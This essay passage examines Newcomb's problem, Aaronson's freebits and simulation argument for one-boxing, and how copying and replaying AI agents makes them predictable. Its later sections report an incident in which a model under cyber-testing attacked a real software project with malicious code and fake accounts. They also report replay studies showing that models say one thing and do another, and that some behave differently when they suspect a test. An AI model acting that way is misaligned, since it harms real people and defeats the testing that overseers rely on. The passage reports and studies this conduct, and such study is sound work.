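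The comet comparison answers a question about freedom, but in Newcomb's problem a predictor can be much less reliable than astronomy and still be good enough for an evidential decision theorist. Aaronson's imaginary machine suggests one reason for caution, since success at predicting socks and buttons may not carry over to a choice worth a million dollars. Neal's groups avoid this difficulty because their one-boxing rates come from people who believed they were making that choice.

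### Why accuracy does not matter to two-boxers

Causal decision theorists take both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99% of the time, as long as their choice cannot affect what is in the box. If freebits make the predictor less accurate, two-boxers can expect to find the million more often, but they have no reason to choose differently.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, who favours two-boxing against such a predictor, suspects that many people would still take only one. He tries to change their minds with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, filling all the opaque boxes if most people are one-boxers and leaving them all empty otherwise. You know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. If you consider yourself typical, your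 choice is good evidence of what most people do, so evidential decision theorists should take one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

This is a strong case for two-boxing in the impersonal problem. It is weaker for the original problem, because there the predictor treats people differently and one-boxers end up richer. Neal replies that the correlation has the same kind of cause in both problems, a shared influence such as upbringing or education that affects both your choice and the choices of the people the predictor studied.

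The philosopher John Pollock made a similar point about a predictor that relies on a gene inclining people towards one choice or the other. Suppose you can take a free test for the gene. Pollock argued that you would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should also take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, answers that the test changes the problem, because once you know the result, your choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. He says that anyone who insists this makes no difference is assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong. Neither argument depends on whether the predictor is nearly perfect.

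### The you-complete argument

Aaronson takes one box, but he writes that only one justification for doing so makes sense to him. It starts from the fact that you could base your choice on anything. In his blog post he imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to Camp Kirkville, a counsellor named Andrew and a candy bar. The chooser counts 27 letters and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this reliably, a predictor would have to know which memories would surface and what the chooser would do with them. Aaronson therefore calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anything able to solve it could also predict everything else about you. He borrowed the idea from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a solution to it could be used to solve every other problem in that class.

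He then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition, the predictor's simulation is another copy of you with the same thoughts, so you cannot tell which of the two you are. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. You can therefore have an ordinary causal reason to take one box without influencing the past.

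Neal had independently published a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), and his 2026 paper works out the numbers. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If you are the simulation, one-boxing earns the original an extra $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. The expected gain is

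½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The argument works even if your probability of being the simulation is far below 50%. If that probability is *s*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*), so *s* must exceed 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the original to get the money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either choice, since the predictor would presumably switch it off soon afterwards. Someone with this attitude should therefore choose as if they were the original, which for a causal decision theorist means taking both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre that a being would be indifferent to the original when it has almost exactly the same thoughts and cannot tell which of the two it is.

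Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay on a physics research programme's website, reaches the same conclusion about an automaton trying to collect puppies. It adds that people create new knowledge when they decide, so predicting the decision requires running a simulation that creates the same knowledge first. But this version requires a perfect simulation, which the essay concedes is impossible if the automaton chooses by measuring a quantum state. Aaronson's predictor could handle that case, because it only needs the probabilities.

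The weakest step is the claim that predicting one choice requires a copy of the whole person. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box you pick, and that choice might involve just a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make any memory or feeling relevant to the choice. Another reader doubted this, arguing that people have limited powers of thought and cannot base a decision on just anything. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could ask whether you had heard of it and agreed with it. Such a predictor contains no copy of you, so you would do better to take both boxes.

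The argument seems right about predictors that are almost never wrong. Neal notes that someone's choice might depend on whether they happen to recall an old memory, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy only by simulating people's thoughts and surroundings in detail. But many people do not choose by counting letters, and a predictor could be right about most of them without simulating them in such detail. When a student said this in the lecture, Aaronson answered that it was "probably true."

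### Whether freebits undercut Aaronson's own reason

If freebits influence people's choices, no predictor can be as reliable as the one in Nozick's story. Aaronson can consistently say that he would take one box if such a predictor existed, while doubting that one could. But less reliable predictors would still be possible, and they are a problem for him. One that sorts people by education and birthplace might be right 75% of the time, but nobody could wonder whether they were a simulation inside it. One-boxers would still do better on average, and Aaronson counts their riches in their favour, but his only explanation of how one-boxing could be rational would no longer apply. He would have to accept the evidential argument or take both boxes.

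A predictor might also run a good but imperfect simulation. Neal accepts that the no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect one. He suspects that a conscious, very similar copy is possible in principle, although some people's copies would often choose differently from the originals. If you might be such a copy, you still have a causal reason to take one box.

One could deny this, as Aaronson suggested in the LessWrong discussion, by saying that a simulation without freebits does not count among the beings you might be. Then you could be sure that you are the original, and the causal reason for one-boxing would disappear. But when another commenter asked how Aaronson could know that he was not a digital imitation of a human being, he agreed that he could not prove it. He also regards the freebit picture as speculative, and a little doubt is enough to restore the causal reason for one-boxing.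 Someone who is 99% sure that simulations don't count, and who otherwise gives even odds, still has about a 0.5% chance of being one, which is five times what a causal decision theorist needs to take one box.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this reasoning to imperfect predictors. They describe a predictor that flips a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about how likely you are to be the simulation. Halfers keep the coin at even odds and put the probability at one quarter. Thirders put it at one third, giving more weight to tails because you face the choice twice on tails. With either probability, causal decision theorists should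 take one box, for an expected gain of about $249,000 or $333,000 respectively.

The same model works for a predictor of any accuracy above one half. If the predictor simulates you with probability *t* and otherwise fills the box at random, it is right with probability ½ + *t*/2. A thirder who follows causal decision theory then takes one box when *t* is above 0.001, which means accuracy above 50.05%. Evidential decision theory gives the same threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, causal decision theory permits the policy you would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

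Their method requires the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly, or at least without jumps, with your probability of one-boxing, so it does not cover a predictor that fills the box whenever that probability is above one half. They also suggest that you might identify with a prediction even if the predictor never simulates you, because it may be enough that the prediction matches your choice. This would give Aaronson a causal reason to take one box even against a crude predictor. But he would have to believe that he might be an entry in a table of statistics, even though such an entry does no reasoning about which box to take.

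## Whether the objection applies to AI agents

When a student suggested that one could learn the probabilities of a person's choices by running the person many times, Aaronson answered that real life doesn't allow repeated trials. Repeated trials are possible with an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by reading messages, reasoning in text and using tools such as a web browser. Its state is a set of files, so anyone with access to them can copy them without changing the original, start a hundred copies from the same point and count how many make each choice.

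Aaronson's definition classes digital computers as mechanistic, even with a quantum random-number generator attached, because engineers can already read a computer's memory and monitor its inputs without damaging it. A predictor with this information can emulate the computer arbitrarily far into the future.

Freebits would not limit how intelligent an AI could become. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from building something brain-like that could pass for a human in conversation, and freebits would prevent only the first. He wrote the essay partly in response to people who expect humans to upload their minds to computers. He thought they were taking conventional ideas about physics and the brain to their logical conclusion, and he wanted to know whether physics gives any reason why human minds can't be copied as programs can. Physics gives no such reason for an AI agent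 running on an ordinary computer.

### A Newcomb game with a copied agent

Suppose an AI agent is about to face Newcomb's two boxes, and the predictor has copied its files and knows the exact message that will describe the game. The agent's language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Another program then picks one, using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the copy gets the same message and seed, and the computers do exactly the same arithmetic, the copy will write the same words as the original and make the same choice. The predictor can then always be right by running the copy first and filling the opaque box only if the copy takes just that box.

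If the original gets a new seed that the predictor can't know, a single run shows only one of the choices the original might make. If the agent takes one box with probability 0.9, the copy and the original make the same choice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But the predictor can run *N* copies with different seeds and use the share that take one box as its estimate of the agent's probability *p*. The typical error of this estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which the predictor can make as small as it likes by running more copies. If freebits influence human choices, nobody can make such an estimate for a person.

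New seeds also change what the agent can learn from its own choice. If the agent knows that the predictor fills the box with probability 0.9, its choice gives no evidence about what is inside. But suppose the agent thinks its probability of one-boxing is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that the predictor fills the box with that same probability. The agent should then put the chance of a full box at 82% if it takes one box and 18% if it takes both. That difference is easily enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box.

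The agent may also have Aaronson's causal reason to take one box, since it could be one of the copies. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of runs that take one box, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the *N* copies or the original. If it is a copy, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 1/*N*. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain is

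[*N*/(*N* + 1)] × $1,000,000/*N* − [1/(*N* + 1)] × $1,000 = $999,000/(*N* + 1).

| Runs | Typical error in the estimate if *p* is 70% | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percentage points | $499,500 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | $9,891 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | $99.89 |

If the predictor runs the agent more times, the agent is more likely to be a copy, but each copy has less influence. The gain from taking one box shrinks but never becomes a loss. The causal reason for taking one box is less secure if the predictor fills the opaque box only when most of the copies take one box, because a single copy's choice then matters only if the others are almost evenly split.

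### The gerbil objection

The objection to freebits that Aaronson considers most serious involves an AI connected to a gerbil. The AI runs on a deterministic computer and corresponds with people at length without anyone suspecting that it isn't human. The gerbil moves around in a box, and its movements involve some Knightian uncertainty. Motion sensors send data about these movements to the computer, and the AI sometimes uses the data to break ties between options that it rates about equally.

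If humans have a capacity for freedom because they combine intelligence with Knightian uncertainty, then the AI with the gerbil seems to have it too. Unplugging the gerbil would remove this capacity without making the AI any less intelligent, which makes the gerbil a "magic amulet". Freebits in the brain would be like a gerbil inside the skull, and it is hard to see why moving the gerbil closer should matter.

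Aaronson replies that someone could replace the gerbil with another gerbil, or with an ordinary random-number generator, and the AI would still run the same program. He therefore counts the gerbil as part of the AI's environment, like the questions people send it over the internet. He doubts that anyone could separate a brain from its noise so cleanly. Tiny robots might record every connection between neurons and build a replica that differed only in its microscopic noise. But if some of the information that matters for thought is stored at a smaller scale, the robots would have to measure ever finer details, and eventually they would disturb the brain's quantum states.

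He concedes that this is not conclusive, because the smallest details that matter for thought may be far larger than the scale at which copying becomes impossible. The robots could then copy everything relevant and change only the noise, and the brain would be like the AI with its gerbil.

The reply also makes freedom depend on how the AI is built. Someone could use the gerbil's movements throughout the AI's training and in every step of its reasoning, until the AI no longer worked without them. By Aaronson's test, the gerbil would then look less like part of the environment and more like part of the AI, but it is hard to believe that this dependence would make the AI any freer. Aaronson shows that brains might differ from the AI in the story, but he doesn't explain why the difference should matter for freedom.

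For Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter whether the gerbil is part of the agent. Under Aaronson's definition, the predictor has to forecast behaviour *given* the future inputs. If the sensor readings count as inputs, the AI is mechanistic, because its program determines what it would do with each possible reading. But Newcomb's predictor has to decide whether to fill the box before the reading arrives. If nobody can give reliable probabilities for the gerbil's movements, the predictor can't give them for a choice that depends on those movements.

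An AI agent could exploit this by deciding to take one box only if the gerbil is on the left. If the cosmic microwave background carries freebits, the agent could use a detector pointed at the sky instead of a gerbil. So AI agents are predictable on their own, but they can make their choices unpredictable by basing them on an outside source. The predictor can prevent this without harming the agent by disconnecting the source before filling the box.

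### Other obstacles to predicting an AI agent

People are another source of unpredictable inputs. If the agent can talk to someone after the predictor fills the box, its choice may depend on what that person says. Aaronson notes that questions sent over the internet could supply Knightian uncertainty as the gerbil does. If freebits influence human choices, they would also influence some choices of AI agents that work with humans. A predictor can prevent this in Newcomb's problem by blocking new messages until the agent has chosen, but it can't do so if the agent's job is to answer customers.

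Computing power also limits prediction. According to the time hierarchy theorem, there is no general shortcut for predicting what programs will do, so predicting an agent may take about as much computation as the agent itself uses. Aaronson sets this limit aside because one agent, Alice, can still predict another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does. For example, a program that takes *n*^2.0001 steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. Aaronson is interested in whether Alice can physically gather the information she needs about Bob. She can if Bob is an AI agent, but she still needs enough computing power to run him. A thousand runs take about a thousand times as much computation as the original's decision, which is practical for a question about two boxes but not for a project that takes weeks.

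Real hardware also makes exact replays harder. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The chips that run large models perform many additions at once, and the order may change with whatever other work they are doing. These tiny differences can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, after which the copy and the original may write quite different things. Engineers can keep the order constant, though this usually slows the model down. Otherwise, the predictor can treat rounding as more noise and estimate its effect from repeated runs. This noise is unlike a freebit because anyone can record the order of the additions without disturbing the computer.

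An agent that learns the forecast can defy it. Aaronson accepts this but thinks it matters little, because Alice can put her prediction in a sealed envelope for Bob to open afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box serves the same purpose.

An AI agent with access to its own files could also try to work out the forecast by running a copy of itself on the same message, and then do the opposite of what the copy did. But the copy would start by running another copy, and so on, so the agent would run out of time before it got an answer. A predictor with somewhat more computing power could run the agent up to its deadline and see what it did then. The winner depends on who can calculate more, as Lewis and Richardson argued about Scriven's avoider.

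### Asking a model and replaying it

A predictor could save money by asking the agent what it would do. Today's best models understand the question. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote DTBench, a test about problems in which an agent's choice is evidence about the behaviour of similar agents, such as its copies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the test's questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly.

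That score measures how well a model can work out what follows from a decision theory, not which boxes it would take. The same model may recommend one box or both depending on the question's wording, and further training can change its preference. A predictor would therefore need to test the exact version of the agent that will choose, with the exact message it will receive.

Even then, what a model says it should do can be a poor guide to what it does. The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can hack a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

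Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned the model to the moment just before it submitted the code. It resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which they had added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs, they let it continue for up to 50 turns while another program invented the replies from websites and tools. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

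After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But with all 16 insertions, it still attacked in every run that continued the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They found a similar gap between answers and behaviour in six of the seven models they compared. A predictor that relied on the models' answers would have been badly wrong about their behaviour, while one that ran copies of them would have seen the attacks.

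The researchers had edited the summary and simulated the outside world, so these runs were not exact replays. So few runs also give only a rough estimate of the attack rate. Three attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs in the original tests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

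### When an agent suspects a simulation

A copy is useful to the predictor only if it behaves as the original would, and some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations so often that they couldn't trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing whether it behaves as its developers intend.

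This suspicion resembles Aaronson's reason for one-boxing, that you might be the predictor's simulation. In both cases, an agent is unsure whether its actions affect the real world directly. However, Aaronson's chooser wonders which copy it is, while a model under test usually wonders whether the people and websites around it are real. In Newcomb's problem, the original and the simulation also both want the original to get the money. A model that suspects a test may instead try to make a good impression, or decide that nobody can get hurt. During the incident, Mythos 5 often decided on poor evidence that nobody could get hurt. It inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers keep such files too.

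Aaronson's argument also requires that the chooser can't tell whether it is the copy or the original. If both have the same suspicions, they still make the same choice and the forecast is right. But an agent that could reliably spot the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality, and leave with $1,001,000. To prevent this, the predictor must give the copy the same inputs as the original. That is easy when the whole game is a single message, but much harder when the agent spends days on the live internet, because the predictor would have to invent every page and reply before the original saw the real ones.
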